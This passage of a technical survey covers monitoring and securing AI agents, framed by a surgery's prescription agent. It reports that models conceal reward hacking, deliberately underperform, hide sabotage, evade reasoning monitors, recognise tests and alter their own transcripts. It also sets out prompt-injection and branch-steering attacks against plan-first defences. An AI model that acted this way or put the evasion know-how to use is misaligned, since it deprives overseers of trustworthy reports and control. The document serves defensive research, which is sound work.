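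An overseer also needs access to the reasoning traces, not just the final answers. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93.0% of the traces and none of the answers. Final answers are short and may omit things for innocent reasons, but a clinician who reads only the agent's final note would miss most of what the reasoning contains.

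Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found models that gave the same yes-or-no answer to logically contradictory questions and supported each with a different argument. At least one of the arguments must therefore be a rationalisation. Models that reason at length before answering also did this, though less often than others.

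### Swapping the reasoning to see whether the action follows

Hint tests detect omissions, but finding out whether the words that do appear have any effect requires changing them. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this with small agents that moved files. It used pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, and gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other version. With its own reasoning, the agent was never seen to move the locked file. With reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The action often followed the text even though the history contradicted it.

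Because the written reasoning in these agents helps produce their actions, an overseer who reads it before an action takes effect can see what the agent is about to do. But the reasoning can omit whatever influenced it. If the planted letter leads the agent to write "the correct dose is 2 g", that sentence will lead it to order that dose, and the log will not record the letter's influence.

An overseer can also use some mismatches between an agent's written reasoning and its actions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a warning signal for when an agent names a risk in its reasoning but makes a forbidden tool call anyway. For example, a harness could hold the metformin order if the agent had just written that the record contains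 no kidney result. The signal relies on matching phrases, so it misses cases where the agent never mentions the risk.

### Monitorability and how to measure it

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor, often a second language model that reads the agent's reasoning, can notice the behaviour that matters. The monitor doesn't need a complete explanation to do this. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates monitorability from faithfulness. Suppose the agent writes that a letter asks for a double dose and then justifies the order with an invented guideline. The explanation is false, but a monitor could still catch the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, to include evidence from actions and outputs.

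*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) summarises three kinds of test introduced in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). Intervention tests add an outside influence, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that it affected the response. In process tests, the monitor looks for the steps needed to solve the task. In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts something about the response, such as whether the model cheated on a programming problem.

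The main score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates. In its simple form,

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of runs without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags every run has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

Intervention tests need a correction, because some bad outcomes would have happened without the intervention. Let $p_1$ be the rate of bad outcomes with the influence present and $p_0$ the rate without it. At least a fraction

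$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the bad outcomes under the influence are then due to it. If the monitor flags a share $D$ of those bad outcomes, OpenAI's metric takes $D/R$, capped at 1, as the sensitivity. Fu and colleagues prove that this is only the best case. The true detection rate $r$ for outcomes that the influence caused lies in the range

$$\max\left(0, \frac{D + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{D}{R}\right)$$

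Suppose the surgery tests its agent 100 times with the planted letter and gets 40 wrong doses, against 10 in 100 tests without it. The letter caused at least 30 of the 40. If the monitor flags the letter as the cause of 24 of the 40, all 24 flags could be on errors the letter caused, a detection rate of 24 out of 30, or 80%. But 10 of the flags could be on errors the agent would have made anyway, which leaves 14 out of 30, or 47%. More tests would not remove the difference between these two rates, which disappears only if the agent never gets the dose wrong without the letter.

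Young's hint test has a similar weakness. The model answers each question only once without the hint, and every switch to the hinted option counts as influence. A model that wavers between two options might have switched anyway.

### What training does to the written reasoning

Reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. When the training tasks mixed mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, the monitorability score, g-mean², rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. With mathematics alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. With science alone, it rose by 0.06 and then did not rise further. The gains for the first 300 steps are based on the best result within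 that period, so chance may have inflated them somewhat.

Better reasoning doesn't explain the gains, since scores for ability and monitorability often moved in opposite directions. The models' responses became more uniform and drew more heavily on the prompt, which contained the hints, but their answers didn't draw more heavily on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues therefore warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model mentions hints more often even though its reasoning has no more influence on the answer. They checked this by swapping the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed with it. The results agreed closely with g-mean² on most tasks for the larger model, but agreement was less consistent for the smaller one.

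Difficult training problems reduced the benefit. The smaller model's average score was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. On mathematical questions, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a model that rarely earns a reward doesn't develop consistent habits of reasoning. Raising the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the average, from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model became slightly more accurate. Harder test questions lowered monitorability for both models. This is a problem for overseers, who most need explanations in hard cases, but results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about the far larger models that run commercial agents.

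Training against the reasoning itself carries a different danger. If a developer penalises the agent whenever a monitor finds a suspicious thought, the agent can avoid the penalty by behaving well, or by behaving as before and leaving the thought out. Training reinforces both because the monitor can't distinguish between them. A 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, cited by both Fu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues, found that optimising against such a monitor can teach models to conceal reward hacking, which is earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In the same study, monitors with access to the reasoning caught more reward hacking in coding agents than monitors with access only to actions and outputs, which is why developers want to keep the reasoning informative.

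These findings are compatible. Penalizing a model for bad thoughts directly pressures it to hide them, whereas rewarding correct answers does not. Even without that pressure, a model may not disclose what it is doing. According to Young, models in Anthropic's 2025 experiments that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Developers can also reward disclosure. In one of Fu and colleagues' methods, a copy of the model receives private instructions to describe how added information affects its answer, and the model then learns to write similar reasoning without those instructions. This and two other methods generally raised monitorability, but the result can depend on the measure. On one type of logic question, one of the methods raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by 12.45 points under OpenAI's optimistic sensitivity measure and lowered it by 6.22 points under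 the pessimistic one.

### Recent models are harder to monitor

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading models' reasoning was a promising but possibly fragile safety measure. Evidence from late 2026 supports their concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage.

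Those tests show what the model can do when instructed, not that it hides things in ordinary use. OpenAI found it better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. But to the extent that the flags depended on written reasoning, a model that revealed less in its reasoning would also be flagged less often.

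The system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model recognises evaluations and, in some tests, greater success at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The trend extends beyond OpenAI's models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in the AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

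One likely reason is that capable models need to write down less of their reasoning. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models struggled to evade monitors if a task was too hard to solve without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models become able to solve more kinds of problems this way, they can also make more kinds of decisions without leaving evidence in their text.

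### Reading internal activity

The alternative is to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activation accompany a behaviour. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it as it happens. The system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes, followed by a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and human responders.

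A probe answers only the question its designer chose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended method, which translates activations into ordinary text. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $x$ into a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor $C$, has to recover the activation from the description alone:

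$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;V\;}\; z \;\xrightarrow{\;C\;}\; \hat{x}$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. A description that omits important information makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions become more informative as training proceeds. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its reasoning. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators diagnosed a deliberately misaligned model better when they had access to such descriptions.

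For the surgery, a description like "suspicious instruction in letter, following it anyway" could reveal information missing from the log. But the training reward is for reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly encourage faithful or even readable descriptions. A fluent sentence might therefore include details that aren't in the activation. Another technique, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts are present at a middle layer by averaging how small changes there affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy text positions could corrupt the average, and their improved version works mostly by discarding poor readings.

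Lindsey says that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and that Anthropic's production monitors rely on tools that do this. The tools can detect things a model doesn't write down, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had made the same change a year earlier.

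Even an accurate reading can show only that the model represented the letter as suspicious when it wrote the order, not that this representation influenced the dose. To test that, a researcher would have to alter the activation and see whether the order changed, as the file-moving experiment did with the text.

### What a log can prove

A log of tool calls can prove which actions an agent took. If the harness records each call as it runs, the surgery can establish that the agent opened the record at 02:14, received the scanned letter, never called the interaction checker and sent an order for 2 g. The agent must not be able to edit this log. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR evaluated transcripts from a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents and found that the agents had made small alterations to about 7% of them.

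The reasoning in the same log proves only that the model wrote it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that organisations increasingly use such reasoning as an audit record, and that these audits are unsound if the text doesn't reflect the computation behind the action. An entry such as "dose adjusted on hospital advice" is still useful to the clinician, who can check whether the hospital gave that advice.

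To investigate the cause, the surgery can use a test copy of its system to restore the agent to the moment before it opened the record, then run the request many times with and without the letter. If wrong doses are much more common with the letter, then the letter raises the risk of error. The surgery still cannot be sure that the letter caused this patient's wrong dose, because the agent also makes some errors without it.

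## Planning first, then executing

A planner-executor agent writes out its intended steps before it runs any tool, so a person or a program can check and change them before the agent acts on them. A log shows only the steps an agent has already taken. Planning first also protects the agent from text planted to manipulate it, as long as the planner has not read any of that text.

### The planner, the executor and the replanner

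The basic algorithm is short:

```
plan = planner(request, tool descriptions)
results = {}
repeat until every step is done:
    step = a step whose inputs are all in results
    outcome = executor(step, its inputs)
    if outcome is a success: results[step] = outcome
    else if 3 repairs already made: hand the task to a person
    else: plan = replanner(request, plan, outcome)
return the last result
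```

The planner is usually a strong language model. Its output can range from a numbered list to a directed acyclic graph, according to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025). In such a graph, arrows run from each step to the steps that need its result and never form a loop. The surgery's graph might begin with "open record" and "fetch kidney results", which need only the patient's number and can run at the same time. "Check interactions" needs the list of drugs from the record, and "write order or message clinician" needs all the earlier results.

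If a step fails, the replanner revises the steps that have not yet run. It leaves completed steps alone, since replanning cannot undo an order that has already reached the pharmacy. The simplest designs have no replanner and stop when a step fails. Del Rosario and colleagues also describe an optional verifier that inspects the plan before execution, which may be a person, a set of rules or a second model. They recommend giving the executor only the tool its current step needs, so that it cannot write an order while it is checking drug interactions.

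### From a plain program to an agent for each step

The simplest executor is an ordinary program that calls the function named in each step. It behaves predictably, but it can use results only in the format it was written to handle. If some kidney results arrive as scanned pages, the step "fetch kidney results" finds nothing for those patients. A small language model can instead turn each step's description into a tool call, so the planner can write the steps in ordinary language. The most capable executor is a complete ReAct agent that receives one step as its task. It could open the scanned page and read the value.

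Using a full agent for each step gives up much of the protection against prompt injection. The plan fixes the order of the steps, but within each step the agent still chooses its actions after reading what its tools return. Piet and colleagues raise this objection to web agents in which a high-level plan guides a model that reads the live page. Limiting each step's tools reduces the damage an injection can do, but the agent can still misuse the tools it has.

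The executor also determines how much money the design saves. The 10-step ReAct run in the earlier example read 65,000 tokens. If the executor is a plain program, the only model call is to the planner, which might read only the 2,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. If a small model executes each step, the run makes only slightly fewer calls than ReAct, but each call costs less and covers only one step and its inputs. The total cost then grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than to its square.

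Del Rosario and colleagues argue on similar grounds that planning first can be much faster and cheaper on long tasks. The saving depends on the planner producing a correct plan without much work. However, the secure versions described below have so far cost more per task than the loop they replace.

### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

Suppose the planner receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and a plain program carries out its plan. The program stores the scanned letter in a variable. The letter can't make the agent email the patient's record to a stranger, because the plan has no step that sends email and no model that chooses actions reads the letter. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity, which means that a run can follow only the paths in the plan.

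But somebody has to read the letter, and a plain program cannot understand it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives this work to a separate model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it as a concrete form of Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model processes untrusted text. CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the surgery, the program might be:

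```
record = open_record(patient)
kidney = latest_result(patient, "kidney function")
change = reader(record.letter, "Does this change the metformin?", yes/no)
clash  = check_interactions("metformin", record.drugs)
if kidney is missing or over a year old or change == yes or clash:
    message_clinician(patient, record.letter)
else:
    write_order(patient, "metformin", record.current_dose)
```

Here `reader` is the quarantined model. It receives the letter but has no tools and can return only "yes" or "no". An interpreter runs the program one line at a time and calls the tools. The privileged model never receives the tools' output.

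*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter also attaches two labels to every value, one recording its sources and the other listing who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Each policy is a short function that people can inspect. One policy at the surgery could require the dose in an order to come from the coded prescription, not a letter. Another could stop the agent from sending any part of a record to anyone outside the surgery.

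### What the protection costs

*Trident* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The rerun used the policies CaMeL's developers had written for this benchmark.

| Model and measure | Undefended agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, tasks completed without an attack | 82.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4.1, tasks completed under attack | 56.9% | 46.4% |
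| GPT-4.1, attacks that succeeded | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tasks completed without an attack | 86.6% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tasks completed under attack | 86.8% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks that succeeded | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but roughly halved the number of tasks completed when there was no attack. With Sonnet 4.5, it lowered task completion by 40 points, although the model already resisted those attacks without it. The defence can still be useful, because 12.9% of attacks in a second benchmark, built for *Trident*, succeeded against an undefended agent using the same model.

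The inability to change a plan explains only part of the drop in completed tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 39 fewer tasks than the undefended agent, but only 20 tasks in AgentDojo have a plan that depends on the data. Even if CaMeL had failed all 20 for that reason, about half the difference would have other causes, such as policies that deny harmless calls or a quarantined model that extracts the wrong value.

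Other reruns found the same pattern. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 attack-free tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with and without its policy checks. Without them, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on one model. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its task completion collapsed. All three works propose competing systems and had to adapt CaMeL to their own tests, so the exact scores deserve some caution. The comparison with and without policy checks is more informative because it shows that separating the planner from the reader was not enough to stop that category of attack.

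### Compiling a web task into a program

Planning ahead is harder on the web, where the buttons on a page may be unknown until the agent opens it. Piet and colleagues judged whether someone could write a complete program for each of 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, before seeing any page. For 81% of the tasks, a program that used no language model at run time would be enough. The other 19% needed a quarantined model to interpret text, and none needed replanning. They assumed that every site had a complete and trustworthy programming interface, but the interface of one site, a forum, supported only 33% of its tasks.

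In November 2026, members of the same group reported results from a working agent, Baya, in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first built a catalogue of functions for each site by hand. Where a site's own interface lacked an operation, they wrote a fixed script to perform it in a browser. They described each function's inputs, effects and possible errors.

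For each task, a coding agent with no network access searches the catalogue, writes a Python program and tests it against simulated responses. A separate engine then runs the program on the live site. If the program fails, the coding agent receives its old program and a restricted error message, such as one naming a missing field, and may retry up to three times. The error messages must not contain any text that a website's users could have written.

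Across 581 tasks and three models, Baya completed 77.8%, compared with 66.7% for a ReAct agent with the same catalogue and a browser, and 55.1% for one with only a browser. Baya's lead over the better ReAct agent was 22.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna. On the shop administration site, Luna completed more tasks in the ReAct loop (89.3%) than with Baya (78.7%). Some jobs that take one click in a browser take many function calls in a program. To reorder an item, for example, a customer clicks "Reorder", but Baya's program has to find the old order, create a basket, fill in the addresses and submit it.

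The form of the plan made a large difference. An earlier version of Baya wrote a structured list of calls instead of a Python program. With Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 66.9% success across the four sites, compared with 82.4% for the version that wrote code. Part of the apparent benefit of planning may therefore come from programming, which gives the planner loops, sorting and calculations that would be awkward to express as a list of steps.

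In the security tests, no injection influenced Baya's actions. Injections influenced the ReAct agent with the catalogue in 16.2% of cases and the browser-only agent in 25.5%. These figures count any step towards the attacker's goal. Attackers fully achieved their goals in only one of the twelve combinations of model, site and ReAct agent, where they succeeded in 5.6% of cases.

Baya cost $0.70 and took 327 seconds per task on average, compared with $0.34 and 87 seconds for ReAct with the catalogue. Most of the extra time goes into writing and testing a program that has to work on a site the coding agent has never seen. CaMeL also cost more than the undefended agent in the *Trident* rerun of AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, at $0.034 per task against $0.012, and a version of CaMeL for operating computers used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended version. Chow and colleagues suggest reusing programs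 for similar tasks. A surgery could benefit from this more than most users, because one program for renewing metformin might serve thousands of requests.

### What planted text can do to a fixed plan

A fixed plan still uses values from untrusted material. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a payment in which every step is the one the user intended, but the account number comes from an attacker. The attacker only has to supply a false value, without planting an instruction. Untrusted text can also determine which branch a plan takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering: the attacker leads the agent down a dangerous path that the plan already contains. For instance, a fake cookie banner might trigger the branch for closing cookie banners and get the agent to click on something else.

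The planted letter can do little harm in the surgery's program above, because it can influence only the reader's answer and the program contains no path to a doubled dose. If the reader answers "no", the patient gets the current dose, provided the other checks pass. If it answers "yes", a clinician gets an unnecessary message.

But the surgery may not want to involve a clinician every time a hospital adjusts a prescription. It could have the planner write a more flexible program, in which the reader extracts the new dose from the letter and passes it to `write_order`. The planted sentence would then supply "2 g", and the agent would order twice the right amount while following its plan exactly. A policy that rejects doses taken from letters would prevent this, but it would also reject every genuine change, because the genuine letter and the tampered one come from the same source and have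 identical labels.

One response is to ask a person before the plan is final. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a planner that asks the user for any security-critical value that no trusted source can provide. The planner also asks for clarification when a branch would depend on something that only untrusted material can establish. In the surgery example, a clinician would have to supply the new dose.

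Planning first also changes how the agent handles the missing kidney test. The ReAct loop caught it only if the model happened to mention the test. The program above checks for it every time, because the planner wrote the check before anyone opened the record. But if the planner omits the check, no model reads the record later to notice that the test is missing. A surgery that reused the program would then repeat the mistake for every patient without a test.

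A third possibility is that the program fetches the kidney result but has no branch for a missing one. If the result is missing, the step fails and the replanner has to respond. If it reads the record to find out what went wrong, it also reads the letter. A planted sentence claiming that the hospital monitors the patient's kidneys could then lead it to write a new plan without the check. Replanning after reading untrusted text has the same weakness as the ReAct loop, except that the attack works only after a step fails.

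Some requests create this vulnerability even when nothing fails. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested CaMeL without policy checks, and one task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that would carry out whichever tool call the file specified, so the file controlled the agent's actions even though the plan was fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar problem when one CaMeL agent passes work to another. The first agent included a summary of untrusted data in its instructions to the second, whose planner then treated text planted in that data as a request from its user.

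### Replanning on limited information

An agent that never replans avoids these attacks, but it can't do tasks whose steps depend on what it reads. For example, an agent can't plan an ordinary request like "Take care of what the caterer's email asks for" without some knowledge of the email. *Trident* introduces a benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave at least part of the plan to untrusted content. In runs without an attack, CaMeL completed only 7.4% with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, including those under attack, a policy denied a call that contained nothing from an attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data.

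One compromise lets the planner learn something about what happened during execution, but in a form too narrow to carry an instruction. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose et al., 2026) applies this idea to a team of agents under one planner. An agent that fails at a subtask picks a reason from a list of thirteen, such as "endpoint access denied" or "input lacks required datum". The planner receives the reason and some suggested repairs, but no text from the agent.

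The planner can change the plan in only seven ways. It can rerun a subtask, reword its instructions, change its permissions, give it to another agent, insert a subtask, remove one, or change which results a subtask receives. A program then checks that the new plan uses only permitted tools and sends each agent's output only to permitted recipients. A repair budget limits how many failures the system will try to fix by replanning.

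Mallick and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during execution, such as a broken document reader. In the attack trials, one agent in the team was malicious. The results with GPT-5.6 Sol were:

| System | Attacks blocked | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended (Magentic-One) | 35.0% | 91.4% |
| Kaer, with failure reports in free text | 75.7% | 74.3% |
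| Kaer, with fixed reasons | 92.3% | 64.3% |

The two versions of Kaer differ only in how agents report failures. Replacing free text with fixed reasons blocked another 16.6% of attacks but lowered task completion by 10 percentage points, or seven of the 70 runs. With a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the version with fixed reasons completed slightly more tasks, so the effect of this change on task completion is uncertain. The total loss is clearer, with task completion on Sol 27 points below that of the undefended system. Most of the unsolved tasks required the planner to learn something specific, such as which website held a missing figure, and none of the thirteen fixed reasons can express that.

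Kaer also replans only when an agent reports a failure. Hiding the agents' text from the planner protects it from their instructions but also hides their mistakes from it. A malicious agent that skipped its work and answered "Done" achieved its aim in 34% of trials on Sol. The same trick never worked against Magentic-One on that model, because Magentic-One's planner reads every reply.

If a kidney test were missing at the surgery, Kaer's planner would receive the message "input lacks required datum". The suggested repairs are to insert a step that obtains the value, to reword the subtask, or to remove it. Requesting the test from the laboratory would be sensible, but the planner might instead remove the kidney check. That would be dangerous, and the new plan could still pass because Kaer checks tools and recipients, not medicine. The surgery would still need its harness to block orders that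 skip the kidney check.

The design in *Trident* gives the planner more information. The planner can put questions to a quarantined model, provided each question has a fixed set of possible answers. A question with $k$ answers costs $\log_2 k$ bits from an influence budget $\beta$. Learning whether a query or tool call succeeded can cost one more bit, from a feedback budget $\sigma$. If everything else stays the same, the untrusted material can then produce at most

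$$2^{\beta + \sigma}$$

different runs, counting runs as different if the agent's visible actions differ. For example, the surgery's planner might ask whether the letter continues the metformin, changes it, stops it or does not mention it. That costs two bits, plus one for whether the reader gave a valid answer, so no letter could lead to more than eight different runs.

The bound limits the number of possible runs, but a single bit can be enough to choose a harmful action if the policy permits one. The bound also soon becomes loose, because 20 bits allow about a million different runs and the median run on the new benchmark used between 19 and 26 bits for answers alone, depending on the model. In the main tests, the budgets were set so high that they never took effect, so the measured protection came from keeping raw text away from the planner, from the policies, and from people approving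 unusual calls.

With GPT-4.1, this system completed 54.2% of the tasks under attack, compared with 20.2% for the undefended agent and 9.8% for CaMeL. If the user approved every request, 4.1% of attacks succeeded, and none did if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. This flexibility requires some of the user's attention, because the system asked for approval about once per run. It also cost at least 10 cents per run, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for undefended agents.

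Some researchers instead train the model to resist planted instructions and leave it free to replan. In *SecPO* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B completed 43 of 60 tasks both with and without this training. In one task, the trained model read that a pair of shoes was rated 3.2, below the user's threshold of 4.0, and correctly bought a better pair within the budget. The training also substantially reduced the success of attacks it had not covered. But this protection depends on how the model behaves, so it provides no equivalent of Kaer's fixed list or the limit of $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ runs.

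### Approving a plan before anything moves

A person can approve a complete plan before the agent acts on it. In a ReAct loop, a person can approve each tool call, but sees the calls one at a time, often after earlier ones have taken effect. The person also can't tell whether the agent has forgotten a step or will get to it later. A clinician who sees the whole plan "open record, check interactions, write order" can see that it doesn't include checking the patient's kidney function, and can add that step.

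*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) builds this kind of approval into a framework for agents that operate complex equipment. It runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. An operator types a request, and the software selects the relevant tools and writes a full plan that shows what each step needs and produces. In planning mode, the run pauses so the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. The software saves its state, so the run can resume even after a long delay. Operators can turn planning mode off, but any step that controls the machine still requires explicit approval.

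If a step fails, Osprey retries it a limited number of times, writes a new plan or reconsiders which tools the task needs. An operator who approved the original plan may not have seen the new one, so a facility that relies on approval should require it again before a new plan runs.

Hellert and colleagues support their design with two demonstrations. In a tutorial, the agent uses a six-step plan to analyse simulated wind farm data and rank the turbines by efficiency. On the real accelerator, the agent responded to a single request by looking up how far certain magnet gaps had moved over three days, writing a script to move them through that range and back, and measuring the beam size at 30 points in each direction. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several hours for this work.

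The accelerator run shows that an agent can carry out a long approved procedure on real equipment, but not that approval made the procedure safer. Hellert and colleagues report no error rates and no comparison with an agent that acts step by step. They also do not measure how often operators changed or rejected a plan, or whether operators would have noticed a bad one. Del Rosario and colleagues warn that a language model can produce a plan that is "convincingly wrong". A later section considers how well people review plans.

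In the accelerator example, the operator approved the plan before the agent had looked up the range of movement or written the script that would move the magnets. Osprey therefore asks for approval again before it runs generated code. The surgery's plan would likewise include the step "write order at the dose in the record" but not the dose, so a clinician who approved the plan would still need to see the completed order before it goes to the pharmacy.

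## Cognitive architectures and belief-desire-intention agents

ReAct and planner-executor agents rely on a language model to work out what a task requires. In cognitive architectures and belief-desire-intention agents, people write that knowledge beforehand as rules or plans, and a fixed procedure applies it. An engineer can trace each choice to the rules or plans behind it, and researchers have proved that some of these agents never make certain choices. But the agents can handle only the situations their rules or plans cover.

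### Soar's decision cycle

Researchers have been developing Soar since the early 1980s and have used it to control robots and computer game characters. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a set of building blocks that stays the same for every task, while developers add the knowledge. Working memory holds the current situation, including goals and recent perceptions. Procedural memory holds if-then rules, and semantic memory holds facts. Episodic memory stores a snapshot of the agent's situation after every decision, which helps developers reconstruct how the agent reached that decision.

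Soar chooses between operators, which are actions such as writing an order or looking up a fact. Each decision cycle has five phases:

1. In the input phase, Soar adds new information to working memory, such as the patient's request, the list of drugs and a kidney result from March.
2. In the elaboration phase, all the rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. Some draw conclusions, such as "the kidney result is recent". Others propose operators or evaluate them by adding preferences. A preference can rank one operator above another, mark it as the best or worst available, or reject it. The phase ends when no more rules fire.
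3. In the selection phase, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to pick one operator.
4. In the application phase, further rules carry out the operator, for example by placing a completed order in an output buffer.
5. In the output phase, Soar sends the order, and the cycle begins again.

Soar withdraws a conclusion or proposal made in the elaboration phase as soon as the facts behind it change. If the surgery's system cancels the prescription before the agent selects an operator, the proposal to write an order disappears. Changes made in the application phase remain until another rule removes them.

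### A missing kidney test causes an impasse

Suppose a developer has written two proposal rules for metformin. One proposes an order if the kidney result is recent and normal, and the other proposes messaging a clinician if the result is low. The untested patient's laboratory field contains "none", so neither rule matches and Soar has no operator to select.

Laird calls this an impasse and distinguishes three types. In a state no-change impasse, as here, no rule proposes an operator. In a tie or conflict impasse, rules propose several operators and the preferences don't settle the choice between them. In an operator no-change impasse, the same operator stays selected over several cycles, usually because the agent lacks the rules to carry it out. A ReAct loop has no built-in equivalent. The language model always produces some reply, which may be a well-formed order.

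Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate workspace in which it runs the same decision cycle to resolve the impasse. Operators there can look up facts, recall earlier cases or simulate the outcome of each option. They cannot act on the outside world directly, because every external command must pass through the original state. If the substate also lacks the necessary knowledge, Soar creates another one below it.

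At the surgery, rules in the substate might establish that the kidneys clear metformin and that, when a safety result is missing, a clinician has to decide. The substate then adds to the original state a proposed operator for messaging a clinician. Soar selects this operator and deletes the substate.

Soar also learns from the episode through a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the proposal to find the facts they used from the original state. These facts become the conditions of a new rule:

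```
if   the request is for metformin
and  the kidney result is "none"
then propose messaging a clinician
```

The next untested patient will not cause an impasse. The rule doesn't mention the first patient's name or age because the reasoning didn't use them. According to Laird, the current version of chunking ensures that a new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. That reasoning can still be wrong. If the substate had treated a missing result as normal, Soar would have learned to propose an order for every untested patient, and no later impasse would have revealed the mistake.

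The impasse also depends on how the developer wrote the first two rules. If the rule for orders had required only that the interaction check find no problems, it would have matched, and the agent would have renewed the drug. Soar can detect that its rules don't settle a choice, but it can't detect that they leave out something a doctor would consider.

Soar can also learn numerical preferences from reward, but it uses them only if its other preferences don't determine the choice. A rule that rejects double doses therefore still applies, however much reward double doses have led to.

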